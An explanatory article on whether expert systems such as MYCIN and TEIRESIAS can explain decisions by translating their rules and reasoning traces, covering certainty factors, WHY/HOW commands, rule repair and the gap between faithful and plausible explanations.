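# Whether explanations of an expert system's decisions can be read off its internal representations

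## What does it mean to read an explanation off an expert system?

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice, such as a diagnosis or a choice of drug. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies adopted them widely in the 1980s. In the classical form, experts and programmers write the expertise as if–then rules, which the program applies to the facts of a case. People can read these rules, at least after some translation, so designers hoped to explain a decision by printing the rules behind it in English. Much of the early evidence on whether this works comes from MYCIN, a program that a Stanford University group built to advise doctors on infections. Whether the printed rules explain a decision depends a good deal on what the user wants to know.

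### Rules, facts and an interpreter

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues divide a rule-based system into a set of rules, a store of facts, and a rule interpreter, which picks the next rule to try and applies it. The rules and the general facts of the field form the knowledge base. The rest of the store is case data, which includes what the user has typed in about this patient or machine and what the rules have concluded so far. All of this is the system's internal representation, meaning whatever it computes with.

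Here is an invented rule, from an imaginary program that advises on sick houseplants:

```
RULE 12
IF    the leaves are yellow, and
      the soil is still wet two days after watering
THEN  there is evidence (0.7) that the roots are rotting
```

The 0.7 is a strength of evidence that the expert picks when writing the rule. MYCIN used a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

MYCIN and many programs like it work by backward chaining, in which the interpreter starts from a goal and works back towards the facts. If the goal is to find out what is wrong with a fern, the interpreter collects the rules whose THEN part bears on that goal, including Rule 12, and goes through the IF part clause by clause. No recorded fact settles whether the leaves are yellow, so finding that out becomes a subgoal, and since no rule concludes anything about leaf colour, the program asks the owner.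 Whether the soil is wet is also a subgoal, but the knowledge base has a rule that a pot without a drainage hole keeps its soil wet, so the program next asks the owner about the pot. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes the same cycle in MYCIN, where the program asks the user when its rules cannot supply a fact, and ignores the rule if the user cannot supply it either.

An expert system's interpreter can keep a reasoning trace, which is a record of the goals, rules and facts it used. In the simplest case, reading an explanation off the system means putting that trace into English.

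### Three things "why" can mean

The program concludes that the fern's roots are rotting, and the owner types "why?"

A user who asks why an expert system diagnosed root rot in a plant may want the steps that led to the conclusion: the leaves are yellow, the soil was still wet after two days, and Rule 12 links those facts to rotting roots. A printout of the trace contains all of these steps. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, calls this a reasoning trace explanation and observes that it draws only on the knowledge base.

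Or she may want to know why those steps are sound, and so why yellow leaves and wet soil point to the roots. A gardener would answer that waterlogged soil holds little air, so the roots die and rot, and the plant can no longer feed its leaves. This is the justification for Rule 12, but the rule contains none of it because the program works without it. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to a cook who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

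The bare rule does not even show what kind of reason lies behind it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN group's book, points out that a rule from A to B means only that A is evidence for B. MYCIN's format could not distinguish a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods) from a coincidence (left-handed people had more than their share of *E. coli* infections at one institution), so the two would look alike in an English printout.

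The owner may also wonder why the program asked about the leaves before the soil. Whoever wrote Rule 12 probably put the leaves first because looking at them takes a second and the soil test takes two days, but the system doesn't record that reason. The order of the rules themselves may have no reason behind it. Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN's interpreter tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. The houseplant program may likewise ask about drainage before grubs only because Rule 12 comes before Rule 31.

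Real users ask for more than the steps. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug, and taped the questions they asked him. One of them, reading the recommendations, asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The reason was that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis, but Swartout had to supply that answer himself. The trials were informal and he did no formal analysis, so they show that users ask this kind of question but not how often. MYCIN had a WHY command, but as Clancey describes it, the command only showed the rule that needed a given fact and the goal that rule served.

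### Compiling down and translating up

Programmers use "compile" for turning code that people write into a form that a machine can run quickly. Expert-system researchers borrowed the word and applied it to knowledge. Compiling downward means turning the principles of a field into rules that reach an answer quickly. In the example in *Major Lessons from This Work*, A leads to A1, A1 to A2, and A2 to B. If nobody ever observes or measures A1 and A2, only the link from A to B matters in practice, so only that link goes into the rule. Rule 12 likewise links wet soil to rotting roots and leaves out the lack of air that connects them.

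When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they consciously took. Clancey thinks the rules are mostly habits that evolved to cope with ordinary cases, rather than deliberately shortened versions of a chain of reasoning the expert knows in full. The habits skip the middle steps because those steps hardly change from one case to the next. If he is right, the missing steps are absent from the expert's daily practice as well as from the program, and an expert who is asked for them afterwards has to reconstruct them. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, came to describe rule justifications in much this way. In the 1970s his group had thought of them as objective documentation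 of why a rule is correct. He now saw them as design rationales written after the fact, which help a later reader to interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right.

The upward direction goes from the internal language to something people can read. In the houseplant program, the first clause of Rule 12 might be the expression `(SAME PLANT LEAVES YELLOW)`, which a translation routine turns into "the leaves of the plant are yellow". Going upward is harder for a system with no internal rules, because someone first has to find rules or sentences that describe what it computes.

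Translating `(SAME PLANT LEAVES YELLOW)` into English reverses the programmer's encoding, but the rule is still compiled because the translation doesn't restore what the expert left out. To restore the steps about air and dying roots, an expert has to expand the rule, which *Major Lessons from This Work* calls "decompiling". The added steps come from the expert or a textbook, not from the program.

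### What designers want the translation for

One use is to teach the system, by adding to what it contains and correcting it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter by the MYCIN group, credits a 1973 essay by Gorry, then working on a kidney-disease program at M.I.T., with making the case for this. Gorry argued that if experts are to improve a program directly, they must be able to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion, in terms they understand, so that they can correct one of them. A gardener who sees Rule 12 applied to a fern in a cold, dark room will object that the soil there dries slowly anyway and that the leaves are yellow from lack of light. She can say which clause the rule is missing without knowing how to program.

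The other use is to audit the system to find out why it went wrong. Suppose the owner repots the fern on the program's advice and the plant dies. The designers can use the trace to check whether she gave a wrong answer or whether Rule 12 is too broad. A missing rule is harder to spot because it doesn't appear in the trace.

*Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, lists four functions of a good explanation: finding errors, educating users, assuring them that the reasoning is logical, and persuading them to accept unexpected advice. Commercial and clinical pressures favoured reassurance. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a survey of 200 physicians that found good explanations to be the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

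These purposes can conflict. An explanation can persuade without being accurate, but an auditor who relies on an inaccurate one will fix the wrong rule. Southwick warns of explanations that leave a user happy with a conclusion but without the information needed to refute it. He proposes judging an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. That seems the right test for an audit, and it is much harder to pass than a satisfaction survey.

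### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the decision, and plausible if its audience finds it convincing. The two often go together, so people can easily take one as evidence of the other.

An explanation can satisfy readers without describing how a program reached its decision. Clancey gives an example from medical teaching. Low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign that a case of meningitis is bacterial, and teachers have long told students to remember this by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research has discredited the story, though it still works as a memory aid. If a program had a rule that inferred bacterial meningitis from low glucose, and it printed this story to explain its diagnosis, many readers would be satisfied. But the program would only have compared a laboratory value with a threshold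 and applied the rule.

Whether an explanation is true is separate from whether it is faithful to the program's reasoning. The account of airless soil and dying roots is true, but it would be unfaithful if a houseplant program presented it as its own reasoning, because the program never computed anything about air. The program could accurately present the account as the reason a gardener would write Rule 12.

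*Explanation (1980)*, a draft chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program that Randall Davis wrote to explain and correct MYCIN's rules, puts accuracy first among its design criteria and comprehensibility second. It also describes the builders' temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or obscure. Davis needed a debugging tool, and a flattering account of the program would have misled him. The interpreter wrote the trace as it ran, so there was little doubt that it had used the rules in the trace. Designers of later systems mostly lack this advantage and need experiments to find out whether an explanation is faithful.

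### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that the representation already contains the explanation, which only needs translating. *Explanation* comes close to this view. Its basic assumption is that a replay of the program's actions can be an effective explanation if the level of detail is right, so the designer only has to record events and play them back.

The proviso matters because replaying a program's steps explains its decision only under certain conditions. The steps must be described at a useful level of detail. Nobody would learn anything if a chess program accounted for a move by reporting that it had picked the best choice, or by listing its operations on the processor's registers. The steps must also be enough to account for everything the program does, and the reader needs a framework in which they make sense. *Explanation* gives the example of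 a program that diagnoses by Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A doctor who interrupts it mid-calculation to ask what it is doing will not get a helpful answer at any level of detail, since physicians do not typically reason that way. MYCIN met the conditions fairly well because medical experts had supplied its rules, in units that other doctors would recognise. Scott and colleagues claim only that an explanation can consist of printing the rules if the rules adequately show why the program took an action.

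On the weak form of the claim, the representation is only one of several things an explanation needs. The others include a record of the case, an account of how the interpreter chooses rules, justifications, strategy, and some idea of what the reader already understands. One of Swartout's subjects couldn't decide whether a patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing. No printout of rules would have helped him, because he didn't know what the program meant by the word.

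Clancey moved a long way towards the weak form. In the 1970s he labelled his printed listing of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." On this view the rules are notes about what some doctors know, and such notes are most useful to people who already understand the subject fairly well.

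If the strong form is right, a better translator could fix a poor explanation, but if only the weak form is right, no translator can answer some questions, because nobody put the answers into the system. The strong form was also limited from the start. *Explanation* concedes that replay does badly with programs that are mainly numerical. Reciting the arithmetic behind an electrical circuit would teach very little physics unless the reader could already interpret each number in physical terms. This limit also applies to neural networks, which compute with long lists of numbers and contain no rules that an expert wrote.

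## How did MYCIN turn its rules into explanations?

Van Melle describes MYCIN's Consultation Program, which questioned the doctor and gave advice, and a separate Explanation Program, which explained what the first had done. Both used MYCIN's rules, so the designers could write code for translation, record-keeping and lookup instead of writing an explanation for each decision.

### Rules built from sixty parts

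MYCIN's rules are written in a small part of LISP, a programming language in which code takes the form of bracketed lists. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reports about 400 rules, all built from 60 ready-made functions called primitives.

Rule 009 uses three of these primitives. `SAME` tests whether something has a given value, `CONCLUDE` records a conclusion, and `$AND` checks that both `SAME` clauses hold.

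| Part of Rule 009 | LISP | MYCIN's English |
|---|---|---|
| IF, clause 1 | `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| IF, clause 2 | `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
| THEN | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative. A coccus is a round bacterium, and *Neisseria* is a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis. `CNTXT` stands for whichever organism the interpreter is working on.

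In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe, who wrote the original MYCIN, explains how a general routine assembles the English column for Rule 009 from stored phrases. Every function, list, table and medical attribute that can appear in a rule has its own phrase. For an organism's identity the phrase is `THE IDENTITY OF *`, and the routine replaces the asterisk with the organism's name. The phrase for a function has numbered gaps for the function's arguments, as in `THE (2) ASSOCIATED WITH (1) IS KNOWN`. If an argument is itself an expression, the routine translates that expression first and then puts the result in the gap. It might put "the portal of entry of the organism" (the place where the bacterium got into the body) in gap 1 and "list of likely pathogens" in gap 2. This method needs almost no grammar, even for nested expressions.

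MYCIN's translation routine needs a few exceptions. The usual pattern would turn a patient's fever into "the febrile of PATIENT-1 is yes", so Shortliffe gave yes-or-no attributes their own pattern, which produces "PATIENT-1 is febrile". When a rule counts against a conclusion, the routine also has to find the verb and negate it. Shortliffe admits that some of the results are stilted.

Scott and colleagues preferred describing the primitives to storing a hand-written description with each rule, because there were far fewer primitives than rules. This also meant that a new rule built from the standard primitives needed no description of its own.

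### What the 0.8 means

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's term for the strength of evidence an expert assigns to a rule. The LISP version stores it in thousandths, as 800. The full 0.8 applies only if both clauses are definitely true. The translator turns a factor of 0.8 or more into "strongly suggestive evidence", one from 0.4 up to 0.8 into "suggestive", and anything smaller into "weakly suggestive".

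In a real case, some clauses may be uncertain. Suppose the gram stain is certain (1.0), but the doctor is only fairly sure that the organism is round. She can type a 6 in brackets after her answer, which MYCIN converts to 0.6. The interpreter takes the lowest certainty among the clauses, which Shortliffe calls the tally, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. Here, MYCIN records *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

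The English version of the rule leaves out some of this. `SAME` succeeds whenever the certainty is above 0.2, a threshold that Shortliffe's group chose empirically. If the doctor had called the organism a rod with certainty 0.7 and a coccus with certainty 0.3, clause 2 of Rule 009 would still hold, and MYCIN would record *Neisseria* with certainty 0.24. The printed rule would nevertheless read "The morphology of the organism is coccus" and offer "strongly suggestive evidence", because the translator translates only the rule, not the certainties in the case. A doctor could easily think MYCIN had concluded that the organism was round.

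Several rules may support the same conclusion. If the record already holds a certainty of X and a new rule contributes Y, both positive, the new total is

X + Y(1 − X)

so each rule closes part of the remaining gap to 1. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the total for *E. coli* stood at 0.55 before Rule 003 succeeded and 0.74 afterwards. Working backwards through the formula, Rule 003 must have contributed about 0.42. MYCIN's explanation shows only the running totals, so a doctor who doesn't know the formula would probably guess 0.19.

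### The history tree

Translated rules are enough to answer general questions about what MYCIN contains. To explain a particular case, the program also needs a reasoning trace.

The interpreter does its backward chaining with two procedures that call each other. `MONITOR` checks a rule's clauses, and `FINDOUT` gets any missing fact from the doctor or from other rules. MYCIN stores its trace as a tree of goals and subgoals, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Under each goal, the program records any question it asked the doctor, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or which clause failed.

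Here is a simplified version of the fragment they publish, for a bacterium that MYCIN calls ORGANISM-1:

```
GOAL: identity
      question 7; Rule 009 failed (clause 1); Rule 003 succeeded
  |
  +-- GOAL: gram stain
  |         question 11; no rules available
  |
  +-- GOAL: category
            Rule 037 succeeded
        |
        +-- GOAL: hospital-acquired or not
                  question 15; no rules available
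```

MYCIN has both a question and rules for identity because it treats identity as laboratory data. As Shortliffe explains, `FINDOUT` first asks the doctor for anything a laboratory might have reported, and tries the rules only if she doesn't know. It tries the rules first for matters that even a doctor would have to judge, such as whether an earlier drug worked. Category sits below identity because Rule 003 can't conclude anything about the identity until the category is known.

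The published tree seems to be wrong in showing Rule 009 failing at clause 1, the gram stain. The organism in the accompanying dialogue is a gram-negative rod, so the rule should have failed at clause 2. Readers can catch this mistake only because they can see the rule.

### WHY and HOW at question 15

MYCIN asks at question 15 whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A doctor who doesn't see how the answer would help identify the bacterium can type WHY.

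MYCIN first prints its interpretation of the user's "why", taking it to ask why it is important to determine whether the infection began in hospital. The designers preferred a fixed reading of "why" to elaborate language processing. MYCIN then prints its goal, to determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 037. It sorts the rule's clauses into those it has already established and those still open. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The open clause is that the infection did not start in hospital. If that is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. Rule 037 also lends weak support (0.1) to another bacterium, and MYCIN prints this conclusion last because it has nothing to do with the category.

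All of this comes from a small part of the history tree: the goal behind question 15, the goal above it, and the rule that links them. A simpler command, RULE, prints only the current rule. The advantage of WHY is that the doctor can repeat it.

The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up a level, explaining that it needs the category to work out the organism's identity using Rule 003. It has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. It still has to check whether the organism agrees with at least one member of its category on certain properties. If so, Rule 003 gives strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that "each of them" is the identity of the organism. The doctor has to realise that MYCIN is adding every bacterium that matches to a list of candidates, since one organism cannot be several species.

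The published dialogue goes no further up the chain of rules. Every chain in MYCIN starts from the same top rule, Rule 092, which determines whether any organism needs treatment and, if so, chooses the drugs.

The HOW command traces the reasoning in the other direction. MYCIN numbers each clause it prints, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN then shows that Rule 027 gave a certainty of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (able to live only without oxygen). If she thinks that is wrong, she knows which rule an expert should correct. When she types HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and refers her to question 11. She can also use HOW on a goal that is still open, to see how the program will pursue it.

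### Explaining a conclusion that MYCIN did not reach

Doctors also ask why a program did not suspect something. This is harder to explain, because no rule fired and there is no chain of steps to print.

MYCIN handles questions like this with a second facility, which accepts typed English. Scott and colleagues call its language techniques "crude". The facility has a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns for classifying questions, and the user must refer to an organism by its internal name. MYCIN then passes each question to one of a set of routines that the group called specialists, each of which gives one type of explanation.

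In one example the user asks why MYCIN ruled out *Streptococcus* for ORGANISM-1. The specialist interprets this as asking what stopped the rules that could have concluded *Streptococcus*. For every attribute, MYCIN keeps a list of the rules that conclude something about it, so the specialist takes the list for identity and inspects the THEN part of each rule. A template for `CONCLUDE` specifies which slot holds the value, and only Rule 033 has *Streptococcus* in that slot. The specialist reports that MYCIN never tried Rule 033 because its second clause requires a coccus and MYCIN had already established that the organism was not one. When the user asks why not, MYCIN replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

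A full explanation can take several questions. Another user asks whether MYCIN looked into a patient's blood count. It did not, because only Rule 109 uses the blood count, and that rule helps to decide whether the organism is a contaminant (a stray bacterium that got into the sample), which MYCIN had no need to determine. The user asks why not. MYCIN replies that six rules use this fact but none of them succeeded, and it offers to explain each failure. He picks Rule 159 and learns that it failed because a particular corynebacterium was not among the suspected organisms. Scott and colleagues concede that the first of these answers was not really complete. To get the full explanation, the user has to keep asking and choose which rules to ask about.

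Sometimes MYCIN could not use a rule because doing so would create a loop. In one case it was trying to determine an organism's identity, and the rule it tried required an earlier organism that might be the same one. Finding such an organism required the aerobicity (whether the bacterium needs air), which required the category, which Rule 112 could supply from the identity. Shortliffe explains that the interpreter prevented such loops by ignoring any rule that depended on something it was already trying to find out. When the user asked about Rule 112, MYCIN replied that the rule would have caused circular reasoning and offered to print the whole circle. Nobody could work this out from Rule 112 alone, because the rule is usable when the program has the identity and needs the category.

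### One object for running and for printing

MYCIN is the strongest case for reading explanations off an internal representation because its explanatory text and its behaviour have the same source. When MYCIN prints Rule 037, its translator works from the same LISP expression that the interpreter executes. Changing a clause therefore changes both MYCIN's behaviour and the printed text, so programmers don't have to update a separate description.

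Rule 037 changed at some point. In Shortliffe's 1975 account, it requires that the organism's identity be uncertain and that the organism be aerobic, and it doesn't mention hospitals. In the dialogue from the 1977 paper, the organism is facultative, and the rule has a clause about where the patient caught the infection. If the explanations had been written by hand, somebody would have had to rewrite the text for Rule 037 and for any explanation that quoted it, but in MYCIN editing the rule was enough.

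This also makes the explanations easy to trust, within limits. If the history tree records that Rule 027 succeeded and MYCIN prints Rule 027, the explanation is faithful about which rule MYCIN used, even if the rule is medically wrong. The wording could still mislead, as it does with the 0.2 threshold, or if somebody wrote a bad English phrase for one of the primitives. But the same phrases appear in many rules, so people have many chances to notice a bad one.

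The translator still leaves out the rule's justification and any reason for its clause order, which Clancey says sometimes "counts for everything".

### The part that the explanation program does not read

A rule has no effect until the interpreter applies it, so a full explanation of MYCIN's behaviour has to cover the interpreter too. Scott and colleagues' 1977 paper describes three ways to do this. The explanation program could read the interpreter's code, much as it reads the rules. It could consult a stored description of how the interpreter works. Or the programmer could write the explanation routines with the interpreter in mind, so that the routines implicitly depend on how the interpreter works.

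MYCIN's designers took the last course and did not try to have the program read the interpreter. Each specialist contains only the information about the interpreter that its type of question requires. For instance, the programmer of the specialist that explained *Streptococcus* had to know where the interpreter looks for rules and what can stop it from using one. This was a sensible shortcut for a single interpreter, though Scott and colleagues point out that it would not be feasible for a large number of rules.

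MYCIN has two accounts of how its interpreter works, one in the interpreter's own code and the other in the assumptions programmers made when they wrote the specialists. If someone changes the interpreter without updating the specialists, the explanations can become false. This is an inference from the design; Scott and colleagues report no such failure. Suppose the programmers wanted shorter consultations and made the interpreter stop as soon as one identity reached 0.9, instead of continuing until it is certain or runs out of rules. Some rules would then go untried only because MYCIN had stopped early. A specialist written for the old interpreter could not give that reason. Even with accurately translated rules, it would wrongly give one of its old reasons, perhaps that the information was never needed.

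In practice the danger was probably small, because one group maintained both programs and the interpreter must have changed far less often than the rule set, which grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978. But someone still had to remember to update the explanations of MYCIN's control when the interpreter changed, whereas the explanations of its rules updated automatically.

Shortliffe also describes questions that MYCIN asked without a rule prompting them. Because the order of the rules was arbitrary, so was the order of the questions, and doctors were annoyed when the basic ones did not come first. He therefore had MYCIN ask standard questions as soon as an organism came up, including its identity, gram stain and shape. Some rule would eventually need those facts, so an explanation that cites a rule can be right about what the answer is for. But it would be wrong about why MYCIN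 asked at that moment, which was to avoid annoying the doctor.

The translator is even less able to explain the choice of drug. In the version Shortliffe describes, rules supply the possible drugs for each bacterium, and a LISP procedure picks among them. The procedure treats drugs as almost equal if their chances of working are within 0.05 of each other, and it gives priority to a drug the patient is already taking if that drug may be working. Shortliffe calls the procedure complex and somewhat arbitrary. The rule for *Pseudomonas* lists colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin at 0.96 each, so a doctor who printed that rule could see why all three were candidates but not why MYCIN recommended one of them.

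## How did experts use explanations to correct and teach MYCIN?

The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules often knew nothing about programming, so they needed a programmer to diagnose and correct the system's errors. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, which does part of the programmer's job but makes no medical discoveries of its own. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) compares the expert who uses it to a teacher who gives a student hard problems, interrupts to ask for reasons, and supplies any knowledge the student lacks.

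Davis published one session at length. He created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and every reference to it, from MYCIN. In *Explanation*, the expert traces the fault by hand. In *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a later chapter of the same book, TEIRESIAS leads the expert to the fault and then helps him write a new rule.

### From a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

The patient, listed as Albert Hall, is a 34-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. He did not catch it in hospital, and it probably entered through the gut. After 27 questions, MYCIN lists two likely identities for the organism, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list, and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* should.

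TEIRESIAS takes up one error at a time, beginning with a bacterium that should not have appeared. In Davis's experience, an unwanted answer often came from a fault that caused several other errors too. Only one rule had pointed to *Pseudomonas*:

```
RULE 184
IF    the category of the organism is not known, and
      its gram stain is gramneg, and
      its morphology is rod, and
      its aerobicity is facultative
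THEN  there is weakly suggestive evidence (0.3) that
      its identity is Pseudomonas aeruginosa
```

Prompted by TEIRESIAS, the expert says that this rule is correct but should have failed for this patient at its first clause, because MYCIN should have concluded that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then collects the rules that could have reached that conclusion and marks the clause at which each one failed. Rule 116, which is for babies of up to two months with meningitis, failed at a clause that requires the gram stain to be unknown. Rule 050 requires an infection caught in hospital. The expert thinks that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule must be missing.

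```
Rule 116 failed (gram stain is known)  --+

+--> category unknown
Rule 050 failed (not caught in hospital)-+          |

v
                                    Rule 184 succeeded: Pseudomonas
```

At every level, the expert looks at the rules that succeeded if MYCIN drew a conclusion it shouldn't have, and at the rules that failed if it missed one. He finds a rule to change, a gap in the rules, or a clause with the wrong truth value, which he then traces in the same way. Working by hand, he can reach the same gap with three HOW commands. For this purpose, HOW also lists the rules that failed, which TEIRESIAS leaves out for ordinary users.

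The expert now has the narrow task of writing a rule that concludes Enterobacteriaceae and applies to Albert Hall. Davis argues that this focus helps experts state rules they may never have put into words. That seems likely, since most people find it easier to say what is missing from one case than to set out everything they know about blood infections.

### Typing a rule and reading it back

The expert types two conditions, followed by the conclusion that there is evidence (0.8) for the category Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS has no parser, meaning a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. It goes through the text word by word, looks for words that it can connect with something MYCIN's rules mention, and builds LISP clauses from them. After 10 to 30 seconds of processor time it translates the LISP back into English, and the result is wrong:

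| What the expert typed | How TEIRESIAS first read it | After his corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's infection is primary bacteremia (an infection of the bloodstream itself) | Treatment should cover primary bacteremia; the patient caught the infection in hospital | The infection is primary bacteremia |
| The site is one of the sterile sites | The culture came from a sterile source; the organism is not normally found at this site | The culture came from a site that is normally sterile |

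TEIRESIAS derived the clause about hospitals from the word "infection", and it would have ruined the rule, because Albert Hall did not catch his infection in hospital. The expert notices the clause only because TEIRESIAS reads the rule back to him. When he asks to change the first clause, TEIRESIAS offers its next most likely interpretation, which is correct. It then proposes dropping the hospital clause, since both clauses came from the same line of text and he cannot have meant both. He deletes another clause, lists the remaining ones, finds that he has removed the wrong one, and restores it.

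*Knowledge Acquisition I* calls this translation from English to LISP and back a "classic test of comprehension". The expert approves text generated from the LISP that MYCIN will run, rather than a repetition of his own words, so he is approving the rule itself, as far as the stock phrases convey it. Some of those phrases are unclear, but TEIRESIAS can add numerical definitions. For instance, when a user asks HOW about a clause saying that the category is "not known with certainty", TEIRESIAS replies that some category must have a certainty of at least 0.2 and below 1.

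### Rule models

Once the expert has approved the rule, TEIRESIAS displays an objection that begins "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis". The objection is that the rule omits the portal of entry, which most rules about an organism's category include if they mention the infection and the site of the culture.

The objection comes from a rule model, a summary that TEIRESIAS builds automatically from the existing rules on a topic. It covers what those rules usually mention, which attributes tend to occur together, and what the rules usually conclude. TEIRESIAS compares each new rule with the model and prompts the expert about anything that seems missing.

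TEIRESIAS also offers to write the missing clause, and proposes that the portal of entry is the gut. It takes the attribute and the primitive, `SAME`, from the rule model. It takes the value from Albert Hall's record, because the new rule has to apply to him to repair the fault. The expert accepts the clause. TEIRESIAS then points out that rules about category usually also conclude something about identity, but the expert declines to add this.

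The clause about the gut makes medical sense because many of the Enterobacteriaceae live there, but TEIRESIAS did not use that fact to propose it. If the record had given the skin as the portal of entry, the same method would have produced a clause about the skin. The objection is a useful reminder, but the expert still has to judge whether the new rule is incomplete or just unusual.

### Storing the rule and running the case again

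Before storing the new rule, TEIRESIAS checks, among other things, that none of the rule's clauses is known to be false for this patient. This check would have caught the hospital clause if the expert had missed it.

TEIRESIAS also requires the expert to type a reason for the rule. Over the years, MYCIN's experts had occasionally found an old rule that seemed to make little sense and that nobody could explain. In this session, the expert writes that MYCIN had failed to conclude a category, which allowed Rule 184 to conclude the wrong identity. A later reader can learn from this why somebody wanted the rule, but not the justification for it, which is why infections with this pattern tend to be Enterobacteriaceae.

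MYCIN then reruns the consultation with the saved answers, asking only the additional questions that the new rule requires. All three of the rule's clauses hold, so it gives Enterobacteriaceae a certainty of 0.8. Because the category is now known, Rule 184 fails at its first clause, and *Pseudomonas* loses its only support. The repair may also add the two missing bacteria, since microbiologists of the time placed them in the same family and MYCIN has rules that infer a category's members from the category.

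The rerun can expose side effects, but only in this one consultation. A rule that repairs Albert Hall's diagnosis could still spoil somebody else's.

### How many steps an explanation may skip

A physician who is looking for a fault may need every step of the reasoning, but one who only wonders why MYCIN asked a question can do with fewer. Rule 140 concludes that a gram-positive organism shaped like a rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods, and few doctors would want to read that. *Explanation* therefore gives every rule a length, which it calls an information metric:

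length = −log(CF)

CF is the rule's certainty factor. A definition has a CF of 1, so its length is 0, and weaker rules are longer. Davis based the idea on a "very rough analogy" with information theory, in which an event certain to happen carries no information.

In one dialogue MYCIN asks whether the laboratory found the organism in significant numbers. Three rules connect that question to the goal of deciding which organisms the treatment should cover. With natural logarithms, their lengths are:

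| Rule | From | To | CF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 054 | Number of organisms | Significant disease | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 021 | Significant disease | Place of infection | 1.0 | 0 |
| 095 | Place of infection | Organisms to cover | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The lengths add up to 0.21, which equals −log(0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9). MYCIN multiplies certainties along a chain in the same way, so a chain's length reflects how much certainty is lost from one end to the other, provided nothing else is in doubt. A single rule with a CF of 0.3 has a length of 1.20, more than five times that of the whole chain.

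TEIRESIAS always rescales the distance from the current question to the top goal to 10, so the base of the logarithm doesn't matter. The three rules here cover about two-fifths of that distance, so if the doctor types WHY 4, she gets a single answer, that MYCIN is asking about numbers in order to decide which organisms to cover. If that is too brief, EXPLAIN gives her all the steps, and EXPLAIN 2 gives them in portions about half as large.

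*Explanation* admits that the metric has no formal basis, because certainty factors (CFs) are not probabilities, and recommends it mainly as a "dial" for getting more or less detail. The metric also ignores what the user already knows, so two rules with the same CF count equally even if she has known one for years and never heard of the other.

A rule's certainty is a poor guide to whether it is obvious, as Rule 162 shows. If a patient has weakened defences and a blood infection that came from the gut, the rule concludes with a CF of 1.0 that treatment should cover *Bacteroides*, a genus of bacteria. A student might well want to see this treatment advice, but the metric gives it the same length as a definition. Skipping such rules is also risky in an audit, because a wrong rule does more harm if its author was certain of it.

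### What TEIRESIAS could not represent

TEIRESIAS explains behaviour as a series of rules applied within a tree of goals, and Davis had to write special routines for much of the behaviour that did not fit this form. For example, if the doctor types WHY when MYCIN asks its standard question about the site of a culture, TEIRESIAS replies that the site is one of two standard attributes. It then counts the rules that use the site, and on that basis calls it "very important" for identifying an organism and "significant" for recognising a contaminant. This answer is more accurate than citing a rule that had not prompted the question. TEIRESIAS cannot explain the final choice among drugs, which MYCIN makes in complex LISP code.

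Another limit, which *Explanation* emphasises most, is that TEIRESIAS contains no representation of MYCIN's control structure, the procedure by which the interpreter chooses and applies rules. Its only model of that procedure is implicit in how Davis organised the explanation code, so almost any change to the interpreter meant rewriting the explanation routines by hand. MYCIN's own explanation program had the same weakness.

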